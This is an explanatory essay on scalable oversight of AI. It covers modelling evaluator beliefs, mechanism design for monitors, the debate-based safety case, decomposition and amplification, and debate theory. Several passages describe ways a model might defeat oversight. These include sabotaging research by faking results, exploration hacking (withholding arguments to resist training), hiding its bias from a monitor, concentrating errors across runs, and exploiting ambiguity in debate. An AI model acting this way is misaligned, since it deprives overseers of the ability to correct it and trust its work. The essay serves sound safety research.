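A person who misunderstands what a model did can still give useful feedback if someone knows what the person believed. The evaluators who were fooled by a flat video approved of a simulated robot hand because they thought it had grasped a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, point out that the evaluators' approval still shows they wanted the hand to grasp the ball. A developer who knew what they had believed could reward grasping from then on.

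Lang and Forré describe each behaviour ξ by a list of features, λ(ξ), which records how far each feature is present. The person attaches a value to each feature, and the list of these values is R. The real worth of the behaviour is the weighted sum

G(ξ) = λ(ξ) · R.

But the person sees only an observation o and believes the features are ε(o), so the feedback is ε(o) · R. If λ and ε are known, the feedback may be enough to work out R, and therefore the true value of every behaviour.

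In one of their examples, a person rates blocks of code. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose valid code is worth 2 points and a security vulnerability −5. The person misses the vulnerability in a valid block and gives it 2 points, although it is really worth −3. If the person never notices a vulnerability in any block, the feedback contains no information about how much they dislike vulnerabilities, and a developer could even infer that they like them. Now suppose the person also rates a valid block in which they do notice a vulnerability, and gives it −3. The developer can work out the −5 from the difference between the two ratings and, knowing that the first block has the same flaw, correct its rating.

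Lang and Forré prove that this works in general if the true feature list of every possible behaviour is a weighted sum of feature lists the person believes for some observation. So the person may miss a given kind of problem most of the time but has to notice it sometimes.

The person rating the code need not meet any of the three standards, because even their ranking is allowed to be wrong. The overseer as a whole, which here includes the account of what the person believed, still has to rank outputs correctly, and it can do so only if the true features are available from somewhere. Lang and Forré propose taking them from the internal state of a very capable AI model. For the person's beliefs, they suggest prompting the same model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. No person would have to discover the vulnerability, but the correction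 would depend on reading latent knowledge out of a model, as the full-knowledge requirement also does. They present the proposal as preliminary and have not tested it.

### Rewards for a model with unknown aims

An auctioneer can get a good price without understanding how the bidders' brains work, because the auction's rules give them reasons to bid. Economists call the study of such rules mechanism design. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) extends it to AI agents whose preferences and abilities are unknown.

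The argument assumes that a capable agent can pass for a less capable one, for example by failing a test on purpose, but a less capable agent can't pass tests that are beyond it. The designer therefore only has to deter agents from understating their ability. If more capable agents have preferences closer to their users', the designer can give more freedom to agents that pass harder tests, and capable agents have no reason to fail them. If more capable agents have preferences further from their users', the designer would like to restrict them most, which gives them a reason to look weak. The designer can then do no better than to give every agent the same permissions.

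In their example of scalable oversight, a weak monitor regulates a strong actor. Suppose the actor sets the dose of a disinfectant. The right dose, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the actor can measure it. Left alone, the actor would choose θ + b, where b is its bias. The monitor cannot work out the right dose but can see b, perhaps by reading the actor's written reasoning. The monitor has its own bias, w, and prefers a dose of θ + w. The human's loss is the squared distance between the actual dose and θ.

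Let b be 0.3 and w be 0.1. If the monitor can only approve the actor or impose a fixed dose of one half, it approves, and the human loses 0.3², or 0.09. If it can restrict the actor's choices, it caps the dose at 0.9, and the expected loss falls to about 0.063. If it can set the actor's rewards, it deducts 0.4 points per unit of dose. The actor then chooses θ + 0.1, which is what the monitor wants, and the human loses 0.01. Giving the monitor more power does not always help. If the actor were unbiased, the human would lose nothing under simple approval, but a monitor that set the rewards would add its own bias.

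Bergemann and colleagues remove the remaining loss by restricting the monitor to a menu of reward schemes. The monitor reports the actor's bias as b̂, and the scheme subtracts 2b̂ per unit of dose from the actor's reward, so the actor chooses θ + b − b̂. An honest report therefore produces exactly θ. This monitor would rather report 0.2 than 0.3, its true value, because that would produce the monitor's own favourite dose. To deter this, the menu also allows one dose that is far too high and one that is far too low, with rewards set so that the actor takes the high dose whenever θ + b − b̂ exceeds 1 and the low one whenever it is below 0. The actor never takes either dose after an honest report, but after a report of 0.2 it takes the high one whenever θ is above 0.9. If the high dose is 1.8, lying raises the monitor's expected loss from 0.01 to about 0.056, so it reports honestly. The human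 can design the menu knowing only an upper limit on the size of the monitor's bias.

Neither the human nor the monitor could tell which of two doses was better. The arrangement requires none of the three standards for facts about the water, but it does require precise knowledge of the actor's bias. A deceptive model would try to hide that bias, and small errors in estimating it matter a lot. If the monitor honestly misread a bias of 0.3 as 0.2, the actor would take the extreme dose in a tenth of cases. The human's expected loss would be about 0.081, hardly better than the 0.083 from always giving a dose of one half. Bergemann and colleagues call their setting oversimplified. The actor's bias in it is a single number, and the actor responds perfectly to rewards.

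### A safety case based on debate

The UK government's AI Security Institute has given the most detailed account of what must be true for oversight to work when the overseer knows less than the model. Its paper *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. The system here is a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. Developers send questions to an offline datacentre, where the agent works for perhaps 12 hours and produces something like a research paper. They then reset the datacentre.

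The overseer does not have to learn everything the agent knows. It has to reward correct answers reliably enough that the trained agent errs in at most a small fraction ε of cases, and the developers have to show that errors at this rate cannot cause unacceptable harm. According to an online summary of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, debate combined with good human input, exploration guarantees and a solution to obfuscated arguments gives a reward that favours the right behaviour. The summary argues that if the agent also keeps training while in use, this is enough for safety in low-stakes settings.

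Buhl and colleagues say the argument is "not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally because AI researchers have mostly used them to justify deploying a system that already exists, whereas engineers in safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The debate sketch does at least include training and checks during use.

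**Good human input.** Human judges will make mistakes, and systematic mistakes are the dangerous ones. Suppose judges pick the honest answer 70% of the time and err at random. Over thousands of debates, honest answers get more reward, so training favours honesty. But if a shared bias leads judges to pick the wrong answer 60% of the time on some kind of question, more training only makes the agent better at exploiting the bias. Buhl and colleagues therefore need a limit on systematic error, both in people and in the model that simulates their judgements during training. Developers could check for such error by comparing verdicts with known answers in fields such as mathematics, though people who judge well there might judge badly elsewhere. Correct verdicts on single steps must also lead to a true conclusion. A debater could use one term in two senses, so that each step looked right to its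 judge but the whole argument was false. Even after excluding questions that involve value judgements, Buhl and colleagues expect this condition to be among the hardest to meet.

**Exploration guarantees.** A model learns only from what it tries. A debater might never use a decisive counterargument it knows in training, to keep people from hearing it, and then no reward could reinforce it. This is called exploration hacking. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built models that could resist reinforcement learning on chosen tasks. The safety case needs evidence that the agent is not passing up large rewards in this way. One idea is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably not holding back. Nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee, and Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that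 it will require new ways of examining a model's internals. This brings back a small part of the full-knowledge requirement, because somebody has to find out whether the agent is withholding winning arguments, even though the overseer can be ignorant of most of what the agent knows.

Barnes and Christiano reported obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find. Buhl and colleagues rely on a newer form of debate, prover-estimator debate, to make such arguments a losing strategy. It works only on questions where small changes in the estimated probabilities of the argument's steps do not change the answer. On other questions it gives no answer, which is safe but not useful.

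**Low stakes.** Buhl and colleagues use Christiano's definition of a low-stakes setting, in which people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions. Let ρ be the most harm one decision can do and k the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results. The product ρk, roughly the damage the system can do before anyone corrects it, has to be small compared with everything at stake. With a perfect reward, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, should then grow no faster than ρk√T. If ρ is 1 and k is 100, this bound averages 0.1 per decision over a million decisions and 0.01 over a hundred million, ignoring constant factors. The system may behave badly whenever it encounters something new, but training corrects this before the losses become serious.

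### The rare case that matters

Those who want full knowledge can reply that a ranking that is right on every case anyone checks may still be wrong on the rare case that matters. If developers check 3,000 of an overseer's rulings at random and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that it errs less than once in a thousand rulings, but they have learned almost nothing about a situation that comes up once in a hundred thousand. If the model foresees harm in that situation, an overseer with full knowledge would foresee it too, without relying on the sample.

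Tolerating single errors is a good answer to much of this within the sealed datacentre. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as it could, and ask how many bad actions successful sabotage would take. Suppose sabotage takes ten bad actions, and an agent that performs 1,000 actions in a run makes one error on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of ten or more in one run would be about one in nine million, so an isolated wrong ruling would hardly matter.

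But errors with a fixed average rate may not be independent. An average of one error per run allows 1,000 errors over 1,000 runs, and an agent could concentrate them by making ten in each of a hundred runs. Resetting the datacentre makes it harder for the agent to coordinate across runs, though Buhl and colleagues concede that copies of one system might coordinate without communicating. They also propose having a trained checker debate each finished paper several times and accepting the paper only if it passes every time. Repeated debates would catch a judge's random mistakes, but not an error that exploits a blind spot present in every debate.

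Retraining doesn't remove such errors either, because the agent earns its reward by making them. When Buhl and colleagues allow for an imperfect reward, their bound on total loss gains a term proportional to the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision never falls to zero, however long training continues. Christiano noticed a related danger in low-stakes settings, where things could still get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces", each too obscure for people to understand. Developers can therefore tolerate rare errors by the judge, but not repeated errors in the same direction.

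Tolerating errors does not work where a single action could be catastrophic. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this, and doubt that the most dangerous superhuman systems will operate in low-stakes settings. They hope that earlier systems, kept under careful conditions, could do much of the research needed to make later ones safe. They also consider it plausible that people are less likely to miss more severe errors, which would leave mostly minor errors undetected. That might well be true of accidental errors, but a model that searched for gaps in its overseer's knowledge would have no reason to limit itself to minor errors.

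## How decomposition tries to reach the model's knowledge

In decomposition, the overseer is a large organised group in which each member handles one small piece of the question, so no single person has to learn everything the model knows. This relies on the fact that an organisation can know much more than any of its members. A hospital can transplant a heart, for example, even though the surgeon may be unable to match the donor's tissue and the laboratory staff could not perform the surgery.

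At the water utility, the people who look into the chemistry and the street records don't need to understand the whole disinfectant plan. But whoever combines their answers can see that the plan would put lead into the water.

### A tree of people

In Christiano's idealised version of such a group, every member is a copy of the same person. Suppose Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, without end. Christiano named this HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". Each copy might work for only fifteen minutes, but the number of copies grows quickly. If every copy asks two subquestions, there are 1,024 copies ten levels below the top and about a million at twenty levels.

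In 2016 Christiano thought HCH was his best precise definition of a person's enlightened judgement, though he said it had plenty of problems. The definition does not guarantee good answers, because if a person cannot read a pipe record, even a million copies of that person will not find the lead.

For the tree to match a model, people must be able to reach every piece of the model's knowledge by small steps they understand. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano asks whether some kinds of reasoning work but are fundamentally beyond human understanding. Adding people to the tree will not help if such reasoning exists, but if it doesn't, a large enough tree might be ascription universal, with beliefs at least as well informed as the model's.

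The tree also has to find the right steps, including a question that leads to the pipes. One of the idealised designs in *Towards formalizing universality* does this by searching for advice. One tree of people scores how informative a piece of advice would be, a perfect search finds the advice with the highest score, and another tree answers the question using that advice. For the utility, the best advice might be "look at the scale in the lead pipes". However, a search this powerful might also find advice that is false and very persuasive.

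A very large group can go wrong even if every member is sensible. Suppose one copy far down the tree returns an alarming message and says the person at the top urgently needs to see it. Each copy above must decide whether to pass it on. Among millions of messages, those that reach the top may be the ones people find hardest to ignore, whether or not they are true. Christiano expected that this selection could happen in a large enough group. Even with the limits he wanted on what each person reads, he thought the team might behave badly in unusual situations.

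### What the whole tree would cost

An argument is human-checkable if a person could judge each step, even if nobody could read the whole argument. Suppose such an argument has 2²⁰ steps, or a little over a million, and people keep splitting it in half until they reach single steps, after 20 levels. The tree then has 2²¹ − 1 = 2,097,151 nodes, and at each one somebody has to judge a step or combine the answers from two smaller pieces. At one minute per node, one answer takes about 35,000 hours, or more than 17 years of full-time work for one person, and training might need ten thousand answers.

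One way to save time is to let a model handle the subtasks it is confident about and send the rest to people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) calls this confidence-guided delegation. If people handled one subtask in a hundred, each answer would still take about 350 hours of human work, which is far too much for training. The overseer would also miss any error the model made confidently.

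Errors add up as well. If a person judges each step correctly with probability 0.999, the chance of getting 1,000 steps right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For an even chance of getting all 2²⁰ steps right, the error rate would have to be about one in 1.5 million. Some mistakes do no harm, for example when two separate lines of argument support the same conclusion. But in a long chain of deductions, one bad step can make the conclusion false.

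Voting on each step can reduce these errors at a modest cost. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, analyse a rule that keeps collecting answers to a step until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single rival, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

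With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote picks a wrong answer about once in a billion steps. A million steps then have a 99.9% chance of all being right, for about three times the work. The required lead k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Meyerson and colleagues tested the rule on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, produced one move. The model received a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the system discarded any reply that was very long or in the wrong format. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle without an error. Leading reasoning models that tried to write out the whole solution in one go had rarely got past five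 or six disks.

This is good evidence that a very deep decomposition can be reliable when it already exists. The researchers supplied the strategy, and every step had one right answer. The formula also assumes that votes err independently. If only 40% of voters get a misleading step right, waiting for a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a right answer to about 23%. There were signs of correlated errors even in the Towers of Hanoi. Under looser rules for discarding replies, the first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. In an argument about water treatment, everyone who judges a step may have learned the same mistaken chemistry.

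### Training a model to stand in for the tree

Amplification is meant to get the benefit of the tree without running the whole tree each time. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed it and first tested it. A person, H, works with a model, X, and they repeat the following steps.

1. H receives a question, asks X a few subquestions, reads X's answers and then answers the original question.
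2. X trains on the original question and H's final answer, so that it learns to give such answers without help.
3. H takes a new question and gets help from the improved X.

At first X answers at random, so H can answer only the questions that need no help. X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into ones X can already answer, and X learns to answer the harder questions too. At every stage H and X together are a little better than X alone.

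*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the version of amplification that uses imitation. Amp(M) is the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M, and amplification repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M). If the imitation became perfect, M would answer every question as the human would with access to M, which is the definition of HCH.

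Each round in effect adds a level to the tree. If each question has two subquestions and the model imitates perfectly, the model would stand in for one person after the first round, three after the second and 2,097,151 after the twenty-first. Nobody ever runs the full tree, since answering a question in any round takes one person's work at a single node and two calls to the model.

Having even one person work on every training question would be expensive, so Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to imitate H. This model only has to learn to split questions and combine answers, which they expected to take far fewer examples than learning to answer the questions directly.

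They tried this on five artificial tasks. In one, the model gets a list of 64 numbered boxes, each with a slip that names another box, and has to work out where someone ends up after, for example, 50 moves. H asks where the first 25 moves lead, and then where 25 more lead from there. The questions get smaller until they ask only what a single slip says, which H can look up. X learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on correct answers, and with about twice as much computation per question. Amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of H's part, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. At a minute each, 24,000 demonstrations would take a person 400 hours, about 1% of the time for a single pass through the million-step tree.

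But no person took part in the experiments. H was a short program that split the questions by fixed rules, and the researchers said the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

Imitation also loses some accuracy. In the experiments, X was always a little worse than the team it imitated. The team, in turn, did slightly worse on each new level of questions than X had done on the level below, because the team needed several correct subanswers. If every answer depends on two others and nobody checks them, the error rate roughly doubles with each level. A model that is wrong once in 10,000 times on the simplest questions would then, 13 levels up, be right only 44% of the time. H can slow the growth in errors by checking subanswers. In a task about finding the shortest route through a network, H compared the model's suggested next stop with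 another candidate and kept the closer one. When the subanswers were inconsistent, H returned a question mark instead of a guess.

The experiments also show how a team overseeing a model can use knowledge that none of its human members has. X read the whole problem, while H saw only the parts it asked about. H could rely on X's answers because X had learned them in earlier rounds, when H supervised simpler questions. This reason for relying on X is weaker if the model has learned a great deal elsewhere, such as from a large collection of text, before amplification begins. It is also weaker if X is trained to maximise the team's ratings instead of copying the team's answers, which Christiano and his co-authors expected in many important applications. X might then find a highly rated answer for reasons the team does not know and would have to discover.

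### Experiments with people and ordinary text

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people can judge a whole argument when each of them sees only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations meant to undermine them. Each judge saw a single step, such as one subclaim and its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. A claim passed only if the judges accepted every step.

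Without any evidence, judges were no better than chance. With arguments that averaged about four steps, they classified 69% of 49 claims correctly. They accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but they also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Rejecting true claims is likely when every step must pass. If judges accept each step of a sound argument 81% of the time, a four-step argument passes only 43% of the time. The researchers also chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the results, which inflates the 69% figure. Under another plausible rule, it was 59%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step.

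Many of the errors came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats", which a judge could easily take to mean teenagers. Anyone who read the whole review would learn that the characters were immature adults and that one had finished college, but these details were scattered, and the second expert could not fit them into a short quotation. Missing context also made true claims hard to support. A reviewer might spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film admirable without ever calling it good, so no single sentence supported the claim.

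OpenAI tried decomposition on whole novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a book, then to summarise groups of those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. The training books averaged more than 100,000 words. People comparing two summaries saw only the text the model had just summarised, which was often itself a set of summaries. Asking them to read each book first would have made every comparison more than 50 times as expensive.

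For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and just over 15% got a 5. Some human summaries got the same scores, but the model's were much worse on average. Whole-book summaries scored lower than the model's work on any single piece, since each level added errors to those from the level below.

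Lost context was again part of the problem. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, at a time. A model that read the whole chapter could avoid the mistake, but a person who saw only the passage might mark its correct summary as wrong.

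Details that matter only later are harder to preserve in summaries. If each summary has an even chance of including a small clue in a detective story, the clue survives three levels of summary one time in eight. HCH has an advantage here because people at the top can read about the murder and then ask what the early chapters said about the gardener, but they have to think to ask. Wu and colleagues also describe resentment that builds through many small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. Someone who never reads the book might have no reason to ask about that resentment.

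### When the pieces are still hard to judge

Splitting a question helps only if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine a case where this is uncertain. AI agents research the safety of the next model, and people have to decide from the results whether that model is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. One subquestion might be how much people can learn about the new model from an experiment on a deliberately flawed one. Experts could disagree about that, but existing oversight methods assume that a single person can judge each piece clearly and correctly. Bowkis and colleagues still consider decomposition useful when the pieces are easier to judge, but say that nobody knows how often they are in safety research.

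Combining the answers can go wrong even when every answer is correct. Suppose ten experiments each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous model. If they are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. But suppose they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and all miss the danger if that theory is false. If the theory has a one in ten chance of being false, the chance that all ten miss the danger is about one in ten. Someone who judges the experiments one at a time may estimate each 30% chance correctly and never notice that they share a theory. Bowkis and his co-authors know of no existing protocol that handles this well. They suggest training an agent to condense a large body of research into a few new papers, and scoring these by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People would then have fewer results to combine.

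*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tries to avoid splitting the task. It starts from the hypothesis that a person who cannot judge an answer may be able to judge a criticism of it, or a criticism of that criticism. At the utility, one critic might object that the plan ignores lead pipes, a second might reply that the city has replaced them, and a third might point to a record showing that three districts still have them. The judge would only have to read that record. In the study, people evaluated such chains of criticism, first about other people's work and then about AI answers on tasks where the AI outperforms the average person. The method depends on each criticism being easier to judge than the one before, but a technical dispute can also get harder as it goes on.

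*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) divides supervision among experts who each give feedback only within their own field, often by ruling out an answer. A cardiologist, for example, might be sure that a patient does not have heart disease without knowing what the illness is. Ruling out one of ten possible diagnoses leaves nine, so each judgement carries little information, but an overseer can collect many of them. The method is meant for tasks that do not decompose easily and that no single expert could check in full.

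### Does expertise come apart?

The main objection to decomposition is that much expert work depends on one person understanding many things at once. Ten engineers can design a better machine together than any of them could alone, but only by constantly explaining things to one another until each understands much of what the others know. The best remedy for a faulty laser may be a change to the software, and an engineer who knows only lasers will not think of it. If a thousand people did the same work in much shorter shifts, few of them would understand enough to think of it either. They also couldn't pass on all they knew in writing, because someone who needs a year to learn a subject cannot learn it from a note in fifteen minutes.

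Critics point out that companies have had strong reasons to solve this problem for centuries. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows how to write one, but an owner who is also a lawyer will usually end up with a better contract than the two working together. The critics argue that if decomposition worked well in general, that advantage would have disappeared long ago.

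The organisation behind the film-review experiment also tried a relay on programming puzzles. Each person worked for a few minutes, left notes in a shared document and passed the puzzle on. According to one participant, people spent most of their turn catching up and often repeated earlier work, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle in one turn. The test was harsh, since the participants had little time and no practised method for dividing the work, but it does show that people don't find good ways to split a problem just because they have to.

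In reply, Christiano and colleagues say that the collaboration need not be efficient. If ten copies of a model do only 10% better than one copy, training can pass that gain on to the model, and the next round can start with the improved model. The copies can also work one after another, which helps with tasks that are hard to do in parallel. Human organisations outperform individuals in many fields even though their members have rival careers and departments to protect, and the copies have no such conflicts. But progress stops if the gain in each round doesn't exceed what the model loses by imitating the team imperfectly.

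It is unclear how much the absence of office politics would help. Small companies whose staff all want the same thing still have trouble coordinating, largely because it is hard to find out what other people know and need. A bigger advantage of using copies of one model is that developers can work out a good procedure once and use it for every copy, whereas a company has to teach it to each new employee.

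Amplification also lets the model learn shortcuts. Christiano and his co-authors expected that a model trained on answers people put together piece by piece might learn to solve a problem as a whole, which could make it much more efficient than the tree. This would not help with a problem the team could never solve in pieces, because the team would have no good answers for the model to learn from.

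Some work clearly does decompose. Factories divide production into small tasks, and the Towers of Hanoi experiment divided a puzzle into a million of them. But *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* notes that not all tasks decompose naturally, that subtasks can lose context, and that empirical tests of scalable oversight are still limited. An overseer that has to match everything the model knows cannot restrict itself to the tasks that split well. If the model's knowledge of the lead pipes is the one thing decomposition cannot reach, the utility will still approve the disinfectant.

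## How debate tries to reach the model's knowledge

Debate starts from the same tree of subquestions as decomposition, but the judge follows only one branch. The argument with 2²⁰ steps would take a tree of people about 35,000 hours to check. In a debate, one model, Alice, defends the argument, and another, Bob, says whether the mistake is in the first half or the second. Alice defends that half, Bob picks half of what remains, and after 20 choices they disagree about a single step. If the judge spends a minute on each choice and another on the step, the ruling takes 21 minutes. If Bob always picks the half with the mistake, errors also don't add up across steps, so a judge who is right about 99.9% of steps will be right about 99.9% of such debates.

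The judge depends on Bob to know where the mistake is, and he may well know, because he and Alice can be two copies of the same model. Irving and colleagues also suggested letting each debater read the other's internal activations, so that it would notice any intentional lie, although it might still have trouble proving the lie to the judge. At the water utility, the model arguing against the disinfectant would also know about the lead. In amplification, a person or an imitation of one must think of the right subquestion, but in debate the opponent does this, so debate could work even if nobody at the utility would have thought to ask about pipes.

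Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. From then on they argue only about the passport, leaving out other considerations such as beaches and the weather in February. If Alice had instead switched to Hawaii after hearing about Bali, she should have lost, because Bob only had to name somewhere better than Alaska. With perfect play, Alice would open with the best destination, because Bob could beat any other by naming a better one. A judge who can only compare two destinations could then find the best of a thousand with one comparison, whereas a knockout tournament would take 999.

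Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In their view, whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

### From a large code change to one library version

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how debate could train a model to make large changes to a program. One debater writes the change and the other reviews it. Their dispute might go as follows.

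1. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The coder traces the function's steps on that input and argues that the value is right.
3. The reviewer picks out one step, a call to a library (ready-made code that many programs share), and says the library does not behave as the coder claims.
4. The coder cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the production system runs a version of the library that differs from the documentation.

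The judge can now look up the version and decide who is right, without having read the change.

At the end, the judge has learned which version of one library the production system runs. If the reviewer was right about the version, the judge also has good reason to think that one function returns a wrong value for one input, because the coder's defence depended on the documentation. The judge has not learned what the change is for, how most of it works or whether it contains other bugs.

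If the coder was right about the version, the judge knows even less about whether the change is any good. The judge has confirmed one small fact and accepts the rest because the reviewer was trying to win and could find no better objection. If the reviewer overlooked a security hole, the judge will approve the change anyway. So debate can meet the ranking standard even when the judge doesn't know most of the facts that bear on the decision.

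### What a judge could decide if the debaters played perfectly

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them, to work out how hard a question debate could settle in principle. They replaced the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They gave the debaters unlimited computing power and assumed they play perfectly. Under these assumptions, H can settle harder questions when the debaters can make more statements.

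| Statements | What the ruling settles | Class | Which problems belong to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P | A computer can find the answer in polynomial time |
| One | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | A computer can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time |
| Two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | "Yes" means that some move x succeeds against every reply y |
| A fixed number, n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | ΣₙP | The same, with n alternating moves |
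| Polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE | A computer can find the answer with polynomial memory, however long it takes |

Here q is the question, ∃x means "there is an x such that" and ∀y means "for every y".

The proof for PSPACE uses the known result that any PSPACE problem can be written as a chain of alternating choices like the one in the last row. Alice makes the ∃ choices and tries to get H to output "yes", while Bob makes the ∀ choices and tries to get "no". Whichever of them is arguing for the correct answer can always win, whatever the other chooses. With perfect play, H can therefore output the correct answer by looking only at the one sequence of choices they made, even though that answer depends on exponentially many possible sequences.

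One of the paper's examples is counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She must say how many lie in each half and claims four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Four is right, so Bob challenges the other half. Alice now claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob challenges the second figure, because 13 is the only prime in that range. Alice claims one prime in 13–14 and one in 15–16, Bob challenges the second claim, and Alice has to say that 15 is prime. The judge, who has so far only checked that her figures add up, notes that 15 is 3 × 5 and rules for Bob.

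For all numbers of up to 100 binary digits, this debate would take 100 rounds, while the best counting method that Irving and colleagues knew of would take about 2⁵⁰ steps, or a quadrillion. The judge doesn't have to do that work, but Bob must know the right count for each half to see where Alice is lying, which is why the proof assumes he has unlimited computing power. If he had to guess, he might challenge a half about which Alice had told the truth.

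The same halving can check a long simulation, such as one of a physical process. Alice states the result at the midpoint and at the end, Bob says which half is wrong, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single time step. But the state of the simulation has to be small enough for the judge to read, and the process can't involve chance. If Alice simulates a thousand tosses of a fair coin, she can report a thousand heads, and no single toss is wrong. Bob could object that the whole sequence is too improbable to believe. Irving and colleagues doubted that a liar's choice of random events would always leave such an obvious pattern, and they left the problem open.

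They also expected amplification to have about the same reach as debate, because a question tree of polynomial depth also reaches PSPACE. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* later argued that amplification reaches EXP, the problems a computer can solve in exponential time.

### Holding a debater to one meaning

In their physics debates between people, Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters could avoid refutation by changing what a claim meant from one round to the next. In a sample debate about primes, the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four, by arguing that three lie up to 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5, the second range does contain two primes, 5 and 7, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If "between" excludes 5, no prime is counted twice, but the second range contains only 7. The debater can wait to see which step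 the opponent attacks, then choose the meaning that defends it.

Physics questions gave debaters more opportunity to exploit ambiguous terms. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a bubble inside an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. This argument uses "the iceberg" in two senses. The displacement of the remaining ice does increase, but that does not make the water spill. An increase in the displacement of the ice and air together would make it spill, but that displacement does not increase. An honest debater can explain this to the judge, but arguments were limited to 250 characters and the explanation did not reliably work.

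Barnes and colleagues responded with cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent from the moment it made a particular statement. The copy doesn't know what has happened since, so it can't tell which meaning would now be convenient. It has to choose when asked whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The honest debater then attacks the addition if the answer is yes, or the count if it is no. If several copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. This happens outside the main debate, and the judge reads only the exchanges that a debater quotes. People can't be copied, so one version for human debaters relies on good faith. If an answer differs from what the opponent expected, the debaters go back to the relevant round, fix the answer and replay the debate from there.

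In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. A problem is in NEXP if a computer can check a proof of "yes" in exponential time, and the proof itself may be exponentially long. An example is deciding whether a map with 2¹⁰⁰ countries can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours match. A short program describes the map by computing whether any two countries share a border, but nobody could write down a colouring of that many countries. If Alice says that a valid colouring exists and Bob asks her for the colours of two neighbours, she can name two different colours whether or not she has a colouring.

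With cross-examination, Bob asks one copy of Alice for the colour of one country and another copy for the colour of its neighbour. Neither copy knows what the other was asked. If the copies answer from a fixed colouring and no valid one exists, some pair of neighbours must have the same colour, and Bob asks about that pair. If they make up colours at random, he asks several copies about the same country until two disagree. In both cases the judge sees two short answers. The copies force Alice to commit at the start to a colouring far too large for anyone to read, and Bob then shows the judge one place where it fails.

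Bob has to find that place among 2¹⁰⁰ countries, so this result also needs debaters with unlimited computing power. He must also predict what Alice's copies will say. Barnes and colleagues assume he can, because he is a copy of the same model.

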